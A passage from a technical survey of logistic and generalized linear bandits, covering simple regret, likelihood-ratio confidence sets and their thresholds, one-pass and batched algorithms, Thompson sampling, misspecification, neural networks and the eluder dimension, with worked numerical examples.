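The first value exceeds T, so it carries no information. (A separate proposition in the 2021 paper bounds the transitory term on the unit ball only by d³, which is 1,000 here.)

Constants change this comparison at realistic horizons. With S = 5, δ = 0.01 and the constants from OFULog's proof, the d² term alone exceeds T for the first five billion rounds. The κd√T bound, computed with the sharper inequality for the noise, falls below T after about 360 million rounds. The constants are large partly because of the radius γ, which tighter confidence sets can reduce. The 2021 result still matters at smaller horizons because OFULog's design does not use κ, so it does not need a bonus that assumes the worst slope.

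### Recommending a single action at the end

Sometimes only the final decision matters, as when a site tests headlines on a sample of readers and then uses the winner for everyone. The relevant measure is then simple regret, the expected reward of the best action minus that of the action the learner recommends after T rounds of experiments. It doesn't include reward lost during the experiments.

*Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible worst-case simple regret is of order d/√(κ*T), up to logarithms, or about 0.0008 with the numbers from the table. An upper bound of this order follows from OFULog's regret. If the learner recommends one of its past actions at random, its expected simple regret is its average regret per round, which is of order d√(T/κ*)/T. This bound holds only on average over the random choice. The paper's algorithm, MULOG,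 achieves the same order with high probability for the action it recommends.

The lower bound needs a new proof because Abeille and colleagues' argument relies on the policy staying close to the best action, while a learner whose losses during experiments don't count can play whatever is most informative. So Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which every action is on the flat part of the link. Each action has a constant feature and d further features with signs + or −, and its score is always between m − ε and m + ε for some large m. The learner has to find d unknown signs. Each wrong sign in the recommendation adds about ε/(κ*d) to the loss, and each round provides information of at most order ε²/(κ*d²) about each sign. If ε is of order d√(κ*/T), T rounds are not enough to find the signs, and the loss is of order ε/κ* = d/√(κ*T).

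The problem is much easier if some actions have scores near zero, where each trial is more informative. Liu and colleagues tested this with 128 actions scoring around 4, then added 14 "probe" actions that had scores near zero and so were poor recommendations. Across 100 runs, MULOG usually needed several thousand rounds to reach a simple regret of 0.01 without the probes and a few hundred with them. Thompson sampling, a randomized method designed for low regret during the experiments, improved less because it does not seek out the probes.

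In each round, MULOG plays the action with the largest uncertainty, measured as the largest plausible value of √μ′(xᵀθ) × √(xᵀL⁻¹x). L is a version of H that uses the smallest slope the confidence set allows for each past action. L only grows and the confidence set only shrinks, so the largest uncertainty never increases. After T rounds, this uncertainty is at most its average over all rounds, which the elliptical potential lemma bounds. The guarantee also has a term that falls like T^(−3/4) but contains a power of κ, so flat regions still lengthen the early phase. The set of actions is fixed, and the method has not yet been extended to changing contexts.

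### Other link functions

Besides optimism, the proofs use two properties of the logistic model. The variance of a reward equals the slope of the link, and the link is self-concordant. The first property holds in every natural exponential family, where the probability of a reward r at score z is proportional to e^(rz) times a fixed function of r. Examples are clicks, Poisson counts, normal rewards with variance 1, and exponentially distributed waiting times.

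In these families, μ″ is the third central moment of the reward, the average of (reward − mean)³. If rewards lie in an interval of length 1, their distance from the mean is at most 1, so its cube is at most its square. The third moment is therefore no larger than the variance, and M = 1 works. This argument doesn't cover unbounded rewards, but M = 1 also works for Poisson counts, where μ″ = μ′, and M = 0 works for normal rewards.

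In *Almost Free*, Liu, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) proved that every natural exponential family whose tails fall at least exponentially is self-concordant, although M may depend on the score. For example, exponentially distributed rewards have mean 1/(λ − z), where λ is the rate of the distribution at a score of zero. The ratio μ″/μ′ is 2/(λ − z), which grows without limit as z approaches λ. (Zhang and colleagues list M = 0 for this case, but that would require μ to be linear.) A constant M still exists for any range of scores that stays away from λ. Liu and colleagues use this to prove a regret bound with leading term d√(T/κ*) for Poisson, exponential and gamma rewards.

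The bound has a different meaning for these links because 1/κ* is the variance of the best action's reward. If a site wants to maximize the number of pages readers open and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the best action has the highest mean and therefore the highest variance and the steepest slope. With S = 3, ten features and a million rounds, the leading term can reach d√(e³T), about 45,000. This is far below the old bound's 4 million but above the 10,000 of a linear model with noise of variance 1. If the goal is to minimize exponentially distributed waiting times, the best action has the lowest variance, and the regret is smaller than the variance of the other actions would suggest.

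Kim and colleagues extend the local lower bound to all self-concordant links, including Poisson, for θ* of length at least 1. The leading term d√(T/κ*) is therefore optimal for these models too, up to factors depending on S and M. They also allow the noise to vary for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, if a reward is the click rate over n readers, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the leading term becomes d times the square root of the sum of these variances at the best actions.

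Several other results have the same leading dependence on the best action's variance:

- *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) treats rewards that depend on which of several outcomes occurs, such as a click, a purchase or neither.
- *Exploration via linearly perturbed loss minimisation* (2023) analyses a randomized algorithm for models in which a single M holds for all scores.
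- *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (2026) covers Thompson sampling, with a constant of 300 in front of the leading term.
- *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) extends the logistic result to models with infinitely many features. Its bound keeps an additional term that is exponential in the size of the scores.

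The shorter transitory phase is harder to extend to other models. Abeille and colleagues describe those findings as specific to the logistic model, whose curve bends downward at positive scores, making the remainder negative there. The Poisson link bends upward everywhere, so its remainder is never negative. Rewards that do not come from an exponential family may also have large variance where the link is flat. This cannot happen for rewards between 0 and 1 with a logistic mean p, such as the fraction of an article that a reader finishes, because their variance is at most p(1 − p). For unbounded rewards with a logistic mean and constant noise, the variance-weighted inequality gives no advantage, and flatness near the best action does not make the rewards easier to compare.

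## How are tight confidence sets built, and what do they cost to compute?

OFULog's regret bound is uninformative for billions of rounds, partly because its confidence set is too big. Newer algorithms build the set directly from the likelihood, which makes it smaller and removes S from the leading term of the regret bound. In their exact form, though, these sets require the learner to reprocess all past data in every round.

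### All weights that fit almost as well as the best ones

Write Loss(θ) for the log-loss, which is minus the log-likelihood of the rewards so far, and let θ̂ be the weights with the smallest loss among those with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. The likelihood-ratio confidence set contains every θ that satisfies

Loss(θ) − Loss(θ̂) ≤ b and ‖θ‖ ≤ S.

If the difference is 3, the observed clicks were e³, or about 20, times less probable under θ than under θ̂.

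The set contains the weight vectors whose log-loss is below a threshold, and it is convex because the log-loss is convex. Finding the highest score xᵀθ over the set is therefore a standard convex problem for each action x. OFULog's original set was not convex. Abeille and colleagues also analysed a relaxed version with a likelihood-ratio set, but its regret bound has an additional factor of S.

Suppose a site shows an article with a constant feature to 100 readers, none of them clicks, and S = 5. The best allowed score, θ̂, is −5. With b = 3, the set runs from −5 to −3.3, or click probabilities from 0.7% to 3.6%. An ellipsoid replaces the loss with a parabola centred on θ̂ that has the same curvature there. The loss is almost flat at −5, so the parabola rises slowly and stays below the threshold up to a score of −2.0, a click probability of 12%. At 12%, the probability that none of 100 readers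 clicks is about three in a million, so scores near −2.0 should not be in the set.

An ellipsoid that provably contains the likelihood-ratio set must be even larger. Self-concordance gives a squared radius of 2(1 + S)b, compared with 2b for the parabola. In the example, this ellipsoid reaches a score of 2.4, or a click probability of 91%.

The likelihood-ratio set also tolerates an inexact fit. If the optimizer stops early at some θ′, then Loss(θ′) is at least Loss(θ̂), so every θ that meets the exact condition also meets Loss(θ) − Loss(θ′) ≤ b. The set gets a little larger but still contains θ* with at least the same probability. An ellipsoid centred on θ′ has no such guarantee, because the optimization error shifts its centre.

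### Setting the threshold with a predictor that nobody runs

The threshold b must be large enough that θ* stays in the set in all rounds. One way to find it starts with a predictor that predicts each article's click probability before the reader reacts. The predictor starts with a fortune of 1, which is multiplied in every round by the probability it gave to the reader's actual reaction, divided by the true probability of that reaction. If the true click probability is 10% and the predicted one is 20%, a click doubles the fortune and a non-click multiplies it by 0.8/0.9. The average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, so, as with the gamblers in the linear proof, the fortune reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

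The logarithm of the fortune is Loss(θ*) minus the predictor's total log-loss. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in all rounds:

Loss(θ*) ≤ predictor's loss + log(1/δ).

Now suppose someone has proved that the predictor's loss never exceeds Loss(θ̂) by more than B, whatever the data. (Research on online prediction calls this excess "regret" too, but it is measured in log-loss, not in lost clicks.) Combining the two inequalities gives

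Loss(θ*) − Loss(θ̂) ≤ B + log(1/δ),

so b = B + log(1/δ) is a valid threshold. The learner needs only the number B and never runs the predictor. This helps because the predictors with the smallest known B for logistic models are very slow, while a faster one has a B that grows with S.

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, introduced this conversion for logistic bandits. The short proof above comes from Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*. The original proof treats the comparison between the predictor and θ* as a sum of noise terms, and bounding that sum adds a term with S. With a predictor from 2018 whose B is of order d log(St/d) after t rounds, it gives

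b = 10d log(e + St/(4d)) + 2(S + e − 2) log(1/δ).

Abeille and colleagues' earlier threshold was of order dS³ log t. In the new threshold, S multiplies only log(1/δ) and otherwise appears inside a logarithm.

Both inequalities require the true probability of each reward, so the model has to describe the whole distribution, not just the mean. For clicks, the mean determines the distribution. The argument also works for other rewards between 0 and 1 with a logistic mean, such as the fraction of an article that a reader finishes, because the average factor is at most 1. It does not cover unbounded rewards when the model assumes the wrong distribution.

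### Setting the threshold by averaging over weights

Any fixed θ can serve as the predictor, and its fortune is exp(Loss(θ*) − Loss(θ)). The average of these fortunes over all θ in the ball of radius S also has expected value 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/δ in every round. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) turns this into a threshold on Loss(θ*) − Loss(θ̂) by bounding the average from below using only the θ near θ̂.

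Shrink the ball towards θ̂ by a factor c. The small copy has a share cᵈ of the volume, and each of its points is within 2Sc of θ̂. After n rounds with click rewards, the loss changes by at most n per unit of distance, because each round adds a gradient (μ(xᵀθ) − reward)x whose length is at most 1. The loss in the small copy is therefore at most Loss(θ̂) + 2Scn, and the average fortune is at least

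cᵈ × exp(Loss(θ*) − Loss(θ̂) − 2Scn).

Since the average stays below 1/δ, the loss difference is at most log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2Scn. With c = d/(2Sn), this gives

b = log(1/δ) + d log(2Sn/d) + d.

S now appears only inside a logarithm. (The paper uses a slightly looser limit on the gradient, which adds little to b.)

The two methods are closely related, because a predictor that averages over weights is also an online predictor, and the logarithm of its average fortune shows how much worse it can be than θ̂. Clerico and colleagues use this to recover both kinds of threshold from one theorem. They also average over a normal distribution instead of a ball. For logistic rewards with ‖θ*‖ ≤ S, and with ‖θ‖²/(2S²) added to the loss, their threshold is

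b = ½ + log(1/δ) + ½ log det(I + S²V₀/4),

where V₀ is the sum of x xᵀ over past rounds. Like the radius for linear rewards, this threshold depends on the actions actually played, and it is smaller if they span only a few dimensions. It requires a limit on the slope of the link over all scores, which the Poisson link lacks. The average over a ball also works for Poisson counts, but the limit on the gradient is then of order eˢn, so the logarithm adds a term of order dS.

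The table gives the thresholds for clicks with d = 10, S = 5, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds.

| How the threshold is set | b |
|---|---|
| Conversion with the 2018 predictor | 1,226 |
| Average over the ball | 153 |
| Average over a normal distribution | at most 72 |
| Large-sample theory, one round, actions fixed in advance | 11.6 |

Interval widths are roughly proportional to √b, so the likelihood-ratio set with b = 72 is about 2.5 times as wide as the classical one, which doesn't account for adaptive choices or repeated checks.

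Running the predictor can still help if θ* has special structure. If only s of the d weights are nonzero, some predictors have an excess loss against θ* of order s log n instead of d log n. Clerico and colleagues use this by centring a different kind of set on the predictions, although that set is not always convex.

### What the smaller set does to the regret

The conversion and the average over the ball each led to an algorithm that works like OFULog but searches the new confidence set. The next table compares the leading terms of the algorithms' regret bounds for logistic rewards, without logarithms.

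| Algorithm | Leading term | Factor from S, for S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OFULog | dS^1.5 √(T/κ*) | 11 |
| OFULog with a convex set | dS^2.5 √(T/κ*) | 56 |
| OFULog+ (conversion) | dS √(T/κ*) | 5 |
| OFUGLB (average over the ball) | d √(T/κ*) | 1 |

Reducing the threshold b was not enough to remove the last factor of S. OFULog's proof measures distances between parameter vectors with the matrix H, whose slopes are taken at θ*. It uses self-concordance to convert a difference in loss into such a distance, which introduces a factor of S however small b is. OFUGLB's proof avoids this conversion by using the weights from the exact expansion of the loss around θ̂.

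Those weights change whenever θ̂ changes, which is why Logistic-UCB-2 needs one constraint per past round. OFUGLB avoids these constraints because its proof gives each past action the least favourable weight that any later round could produce.

The full bound for clicks is of order d√(T/κ*) + κd². The second term always contains κ, whereas the corresponding terms for OFULog and OFULog+ can be much smaller when there are few bad actions. It is not known whether the leading term is optimal in S. According to Lee and colleagues, the lower bound of Abeille and colleagues is (d/S)√(T/κ*) when the dependence on S is included.

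Lee and colleagues tested OFUGLB on logistic bandits with two features and 20 new actions per round, for 10,000 rounds and ten repetitions, using the theorem's constants without tuning. OFUGLB had among the lowest regrets for every S, and the lowest for S = 8 and 10. A version with an ellipsoidal confidence set did worse but still beat OFULog+, even though OFULog+ had a much smaller set at the end of the run, so set size alone does not determine regret.

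### Updating without stored data

A full refit in round t goes through about t past rewards at least once. Refitting every round for a million rounds therefore means processing at least about 5 × 10¹¹ terms. The learner also has to store every feature vector and reward.

GLB-OMD, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, processes each reward once and then discards it. It keeps only the current weights θ_t and a matrix H_t, which starts at λI. One round goes like this:

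1. Play the action with the highest xᵀθ_t + β√(xᵀH_t⁻¹x), and observe the reward.
2. Approximate the log-loss of this one reward by a quadratic function around θ_t.
3. Let θ_{t+1} be the allowed weights that minimize this quadratic plus (1/2η)(θ − θ_t)ᵀH_t(θ − θ_t).
4. Add μ′(xᵀθ_{t+1}) x xᵀ to H_t.

The penalty in step 3 keeps the new weights close to the old ones in directions where the learner has a lot of data. This kind of update is called online mirror descent. The step size is η = 1 + S for logistic rewards.

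For example, suppose the only feature is a constant, S = 5, H_t is 100, and the current weight is −2, which gives a click probability of 11.9%. A click moves the weight to −1.95, and a non-click moves it to −2.007. If −2 came from a full fit to the earlier data, refitting with the new observation would move it only about a sixth as far in either case, so the one-pass estimate is noisier.

The proof compares the loss of θ* with the loss of the updated weights, where θ_{t+1} is evaluated on the reward from round t. The betting argument doesn't apply directly, because θ_{t+1} was computed using that reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce a predictor that averages over a normal distribution around θ_t and uses only earlier rewards. By the betting argument, the loss of θ* exceeds this predictor's loss by at most log(1/δ). The predictor's loss exceeds that of the updated weights by an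 amount of order dη log t plus a term for how far the weights moved, and the penalty in step 3 cancels that term.

With d = 10, S = 5, δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the radius β from their theorem is about 313. The ellipsoid around a full fit has a radius of about 43 if it uses OFUGLB's threshold. Most of the difference comes from the large λ that the one-pass proof requires. The regret bound is of order

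dS√(S² + log T) × √(T log T/κ*),

plus a term of order κd² that grows only logarithmically with T. The next table compares this with earlier methods. It shows only the dependence on κ, T and S in the leading term, and leaves out logarithms.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Extra factor from S | Time in round t | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-UCB (2010) | κ√T | in κ | t | t |
| GLOC (2017) | κ√T | in κ | constant | constant |
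| ECOLog (2022, clicks only) | √(T/κ*) | S | log t | constant |
| OFUGLB (2024) | √(T/κ*) | none for clicks | t | t |
| GLB-OMD (2025) | √(T/κ*) | up to S² | constant | constant |

"Constant" here means independent of t. With d features and K actions, one round of GLB-OMD takes on the order of d³ + d²K operations, or about 3,000 for ten features and 20 actions.

Zhang and colleagues compared these algorithms in simulations with S = 3, 5 and 7, repeating each run ten times. On logistic rewards, OFUGLB had the lowest regret and the longest running time, and GLB-OMD had slightly higher regret. GLOC was the fastest but had relatively large regret. On Poisson rewards, GLB-OMD used about a thousandth of OFUGLB's computation and had modestly higher regret. Whether a one-pass method can drop the S² is an open question, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that an adaptive warm-up might reduce it.

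### Refitting only a few times

A site may also want to refit rarely because each new model has to pass checks before it goes live. In a clinical trial, results often arrive for a whole group of patients at once. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity* (Sawarni, Das and colleagues, 2024) studies both situations for bounded rewards, with one algorithm that sets the refit times as it runs and another that fixes them in advance.

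The first algorithm, RS-GLinCB, extends the linear bandit rule of recomputing only when the determinant of a matrix has doubled. It weights the matrix by estimated slopes, which is safe only if those estimates are accurate. To keep them accurate, the algorithm plays the widest action whenever any available action has a squared width above 1/(γ²κ), where γ is of order S√(d log T). It adds the resulting reward to a separate pool of data used to estimate the slopes. Otherwise, it uses the pool to rule out actions and plays the remaining one with the highest upper confidence bound.

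The algorithm's regret has a leading term of order d√(T/κ*), without S, but achieving this requires a non-convex projection. A convex version has additional factors of S. The number of updates is of order S²κd² (log T)², which is small relative to T only when T is very large. With S = 5, κ = 150, ten features and a million rounds, γ is about 1,700. An action of length 1 then keeps triggering the first check until the pool's design matrix reaches about 430 million in that action's direction, so the algorithm would explore in every round.

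In Lee and colleagues' experiments, RS-GLinCB with its theoretical constants had the highest regret of all the algorithms tested. Sawarni and colleagues replaced the constant in the first check with 0.01 in their simulations and used all the data for the estimate. With five features and 20,000 rounds, this version had lower regret than ECOLog and GLOC. It took about a fifth of ECOLog's running time when κ was 9 and slightly more than a third when κ was 142.

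A fixed schedule can work with far fewer updates if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose batch k lasts T^(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) rounds and the learner refits only at the end of each batch. The loss per round in batch k is of order one over the square root of the previous batch's length, so the total loss in each batch is of order √T.

For a million rounds, the first four batches last about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 rounds, and the fifth covers the rest. This takes four refits, whereas the determinant rule allows up to 166 for ten features. The number of batches grows like log log T. With only three batches, the leading term in Sawarni and colleagues' regret bound is of order T^(2/3), the same rate as for ε-greedy.

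Computation time depends on how actions are chosen as well as on the number of updates. B-GLinCB, the algorithm of Sawarni and colleagues for fixed schedules, plans how often to play each action so that the largest width is as small as possible, and this planning is slow. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, avoid it. Because the widths depend on features, not rewards, the learner can keep updating its design matrix within a batch even if no rewards have arrived. Their method plays the remaining action with the largest width for part of each batch and the action with the highest estimated reward for the rest.

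For linear rewards with ten features, 5,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, one method took 13 seconds, while a method from 2021 took 1,300 seconds. The version for generalized linear rewards, BGLE, also needs only about log log T updates over T rounds.

Both fixed schedules are weak in the early phase, when the learner doesn't yet know the slopes. This phase adds a term of order d²e^(2S)(S²κT)^(1/3) to the regret of B-GLinCB and a term of order d²Se^(8S)T^(1/3) to the regret of BGLE. With d = 10, S = 5 and κ = 150, the B-GLinCB term alone exceeds T until T is about 2 × 10¹¹, and the BGLE term alone exceeds T until T is about 10³⁰. Yu and Oh note that a finer analysis of BGLE could replace the exponential with a dependence on κ.

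### Exploring at random instead of optimistically

Thompson sampling replaces the search over a confidence set with a random draw. GLM-TSL, a version analysed by Kveton and colleagues, draws weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance a²H⁻¹, then plays the action with the highest score under those weights. With a = 1, the distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior. After the draw, the learner only has to maximize a linear function over the actions, which can be much easier than searching a confidence set when there are very many actions.

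The regret proof needs a larger a. The estimated score of the best action may be too low by up to β standard errors, where β is the radius of the confidence set. If a = β, this gap is at most one standard deviation of the sampled score. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation with probability about 16%, so the sampled score of the best action is at least its true score with probability about 16% or more, which is enough for the proof.

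But the draw also adds noise to every other action's score. The largest error is about √(2 log K) standard deviations among K actions, and about √d over all directions at once. The chosen action's score can therefore be too high by β√(2 log K) or β√d standard errors, compared with a limit of order β under optimism. The regret bound increases by the same factor, up to constants. Kveton and colleagues prove a bound of order d√(T log K), up to logarithms of T, and the bounds for unlimited actions are of order d^1.5 √T.

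Multiplying the covariance by a² has roughly the same effect as tempering, which means raising the likelihood to the power 1/a² before computing the posterior. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) uses tempering to account for the inflated variance.

The other algorithm, GLM-FPL, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation a to every past reward, refits the model to the noisy data, and plays the action with the highest estimated reward. It needs only a fitting routine and no matrix, but it has to refit in every round because it draws new noise each time.

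When clicks are rare, the noise in GLM-FPL has a larger effect than the draw in GLM-TSL. Suppose a site has shown an article with a constant feature 100 times and got 10 clicks. The curvature H is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. GLM-TSL changes the score by about a/√9 = 0.33a. The noise in GLM-FPL adds up to about 10a clicks, which changes the score by 10a/9 = 1.1a. The ratio is 1/√μ′, because GLM-FPL adds the same noise to every reward however much that reward varies. EVILL, from 2023 work on linearly perturbed losses, avoids this by adapting the size of its perturbations to the data.

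In simulations by Lee and colleagues, EVILL with an untuned heuristic noise level did about as well as OFUGLB for small S. With the noise level from its theorem, it had the highest or second-highest regret in additional tests with ten actions per round.

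## Which steps of the argument fail for a neural network?

A generalized linear model is of little use if no weights θ make μ(xᵀθ) match the true expected rewards, which is the usual reason for switching to a neural network. Each unit of a network applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network combines the units' outputs. A large enough network can approximate any continuous reward function. But the linear regret proof relies on a fit that the learner can compute, a small confidence radius and a small sum of squared widths, and none of these is guaranteed for a network.

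### What a wrong model costs

Suppose the best linear model is off by at most ε, so that every action's expected reward is within ε of xᵀθ*. Each past reward then contains noise plus an error of size up to ε, and the error doesn't average out. After t rounds, these errors can shift the estimated reward of an action x by up to ε√t w(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The radius therefore has to grow from β to β + ε√t. The widths add up as before, which gives regret of order

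d√T + ε√d T,

up to logarithms. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) lists this as a known bound for misspecified linear bandits, as researchers call the problem, together with a lower bound of order εT. With ten features, a million readers and ε = 0.01, the new term is about 300,000 clicks, whereas the whole bound for an exact model with S = 1 was about 200,000.

The factor √d can be unavoidable when there are many actions. Take a million vectors of length 1 in 1,001 dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above ⅓ in absolute value. (Random vectors almost certainly satisfy this.) One secret action has reward 3ε and all others have reward 0. The linear model whose weights are 3ε times the secret vector predicts 3ε for the secret action and a value within ε of 0 for every other, so its error never exceeds ε. But trying any other action rules out only that action,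 so the learner has to try half a million of them on average to find the secret one. The regret over a million rounds is then about 1.5εT. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the general version, in which the regret per round is of order ε√(d/log m) until the learner has tried a good share of the m actions.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where only one action deviates from the linear model. The argument starts with a linear problem that has about √T actions. An algorithm with low regret can play suboptimal actions only about √T times in total, so it plays at least one of them just a few times. If we raise that action's reward until it is the best one, the algorithm still rarely plays it, so its regret is proportional to T.

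Small model errors need not make regret grow with T if the best action is clearly better than the rest. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that if the gap is at least Δ, an algorithm can keep its total regret constant as long as the error ε is below about Δ/√d. Above that level, regret can grow in proportion to T until there have been as many rounds as actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors for worse actions. The error at each action can be up to a fraction ρ of that action's regret, so the model must be exact at the best action. An algorithm can still achieve regret of order √T if ρ is at most of order 1/√d.

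A site can't easily check either condition because it doesn't know the true rewards. Replacing the linear model with a network makes ε smaller, but the rest of the proof no longer holds.

### Fitting the network

The loss of a network is not convex in its weights. For example, suppose a network has two units, each applying relu(z) = max(z, 0), and its output is relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Swapping the two units' weights changes the weight vector but not the function. Averaging the two weight vectors gives a different function, 2 relu((x₁ + x₂)/2). At x = (1, −1), the original output is 1 and the new one is 0. So two weight vectors can both fit perfectly while their average fits badly, and a training algorithm may stop at weights that are far from the best fit. The linear formula for θ̂ − θ* does not describe such weights.

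An ellipsoid around the fitted weights is also the wrong shape for a confidence set. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, ways without changing the function, and the ellipsoid would contain only the orderings whose weights are close to the fitted ones. The distance between two weight vectors is therefore a poor measure of how much their predictions differ.

The likelihood-ratio set partly solves both problems, because it tolerates an inexact fit and depends on how well the weights predict, not on their distance from the fitted weights. Foster and Rakhlin describe a counterpart for least squares, which contains every function in the class whose sum of squared errors exceeds the minimum by at most β². For a class of N functions with values between 0 and 1, β² = 8 log(N/δ) keeps the true function in the set in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument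 does not require convexity, and weight vectors that give the same function are either all in the set or all outside it.

The remaining difficulty is computational. An optimistic learner must find the highest reward that any function in the confidence set assigns to an action, which means maximizing over a non-convex set of weights. If the actions are continuous, choosing the best action is hard even for a learner that knows the network's weights, because maximizing a network's output over its inputs is intractable in general (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021, *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*).

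### More weights than rounds

For a linear model, β² is of order d log T. Applying the same counting argument to a fine grid of weight vectors gives order p log T for a model with p weights. A small network with 100 inputs, one layer of 100 units and one output has 10,100 weights. Replacing d with p in the linear regret bound d√T gives about 10 million for a million readers, which is ten times the largest possible regret. The bound would become informative only after p² rounds, which is about 100 million for this network and 10¹² for one with a million weights.

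Such a large radius might be necessary when the network can fit its data perfectly. Suppose every article has a click probability of 50% and the network is large enough to fit 10,000 past reactions perfectly. The log-loss of the true model is then 10,000 × log 2, or about 6,930, while that of the fitted network is almost zero. The threshold b of a likelihood-ratio set must therefore be at least about 6,930 for the set to contain the true model. But the set then also contains networks that reproduce all past clicks and predict a click probability of nearly 100% for any new article we choose. Every new article has about the same upper confidence bound, so an optimistic algorithm can't use the bounds to rank them.

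The number of weights p is a crude measure of a network's complexity, because training with penalties or early stopping doesn't use all of the network's flexibility. Results on wide networks replace p with an effective dimension that can be much smaller. But a small confidence radius is not enough for the proof, because the confidence widths must also shrink.

### How often can a model surprise the learner?

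The elliptical potential lemma works because each action has a fixed feature vector. In a network, the corresponding vector is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which changes with the weights. For a unit relu(xᵀθ − b), the gradient with respect to θ is x where the unit is active and zero elsewhere, so an action played where the unit is inactive would add nothing to the design matrix.

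In 2013 Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, found a replacement that needs no feature vectors. Fix a true function f* and a scale ε. (From here on, ε is a scale and not a model error.) Now look for a sequence of actions x₁, x₂, … such that for each xᵢ, some function f in the class satisfies

sum over j < i of (f(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε², but |f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε.

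Such an f agrees with f* on all earlier actions but differs from it on the next one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence, over all f* in the class and all scales of at least ε. This variant is slightly smaller than the original eluder dimension, which compares two arbitrary functions in the class.

The width of an action is the largest error at that action among functions whose squared errors on past actions add up to at most β². A counting argument limits the number of rounds in which the played action has a width above α. An action depends on a group of earlier actions if every function whose squared errors on the group add up to at most α² also has an error of at most α at the action. If the played action has a width above α, some function f in the set has an error above α there, so its squared errors add up to more than α² on every group the action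 depends on. Since the squared errors of f add up to at most β² over all past actions, the action depends on at most β²/α² disjoint groups. If m rounds have widths above α, we can divide their actions into groups no longer than the eluder dimension D until one action depends on at least m/D − 1 disjoint groups. Therefore m is at most (β²/α² + 1)D.

The k-th largest width is then at most of order β√(D/k). Summing over T rounds gives β√(DT), and the regret is of order √(DT log N) for a class of N functions. For linear models, D is of order d log(1/ε), which recovers the linear bound.

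For a generalized linear model, reward errors lie between 1/κ and L times the corresponding score errors. A surprising action must therefore have a squared linear-model width of at least 1/(2L²κ²), for a suitable λ. Each surprise multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + 1/(2L²κ²), so the number of surprises is at most of order (Lκ)²d, up to logarithms. This gives a regret bound of order Lκd√T, the same as for GLM-UCB. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) presents it as an advantage of the method that the bound follows almost immediately from the linear case, whereas Filippi and colleagues needed a separate analysis.

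| Reward model | Order of the eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K |
| Linear, d features | d |
| Quadratic in d features | d² |
| Generalized linear | (Lκ)²d |
| Parity of a subset of d signs | d |
| One ReLU unit | exponential in d |

The entry for quadratic functions comes from a 2014 result cited in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020). The last two rows come from *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which shows that a function class can have a small eluder dimension even if no generalized linear model with few features represents it. Parities are an example. A parity function multiplies some of the d entries of x, each of which is 1 or −1. With d = 20, any generalized linear model that represents all parities needs at least 1,023 features, but a learner can be surprised at most 20 times.

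A small class of functions can still have a large eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions and N kinds of reader. The true reward is always ½ for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The class also contains N wrong functions. Each is wrong about a different kind of reader, for whom it predicts 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, and matches the truth for all others. When a new kind of reader arrives, the data can't exclude the corresponding wrong function, so the optimistic learner chooses action 2 and loses ½. With 10,000 kinds of reader it loses 5,000 in total, even though the log of the class size, log(N + 1), is only about 9 and the confidence radius is small. Methods that need no confidence set avoid most of this loss when there are few actions.

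### The factor κ in the eluder dimension

A sharper analysis cannot remove κ from the eluder dimension of logistic models, even though optimistic algorithms for logistic rewards do better than κd√T. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that for some sets of actions this dimension grows exponentially in S. They measure surprise by a function's extra log-loss compared with the truth, which suits clicks better than squared error. The result limits what proofs based on the eluder dimension can achieve, but the bound is weak in practice. With the theorem's constants, it exceeds d only if S is about 300 or more.

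The remedy is to count surprises only among functions already close to the truth, meaning those whose extra loss is at most about 1/(4κ). The eluder dimension of this neighbourhood is of order d log T and does not depend on κ. The number of rounds in which the confidence set still contains functions outside the neighbourhood adds a separate term to the regret, and this term does depend on κ. For logistic models the regret is of order d√(S p T), up to logarithms, where p is the average cost of the best action, plus a term that grows like eˢ but only logarithmically with T. A similar bound holds for small rewards, such as low click rates. The theorem covers any rewards between 0 and 1 with a logistic mean.

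The neighbourhood shrinks as κ grows, and it disappears if the link is completely flat somewhere. That is the situation with a ReLU unit.

### A reward that is zero almost everywhere

Suppose actions and weights are vectors of length 1 in 20 dimensions, and the expected reward is

20 × max(0, xᵀθ* − 0.95).

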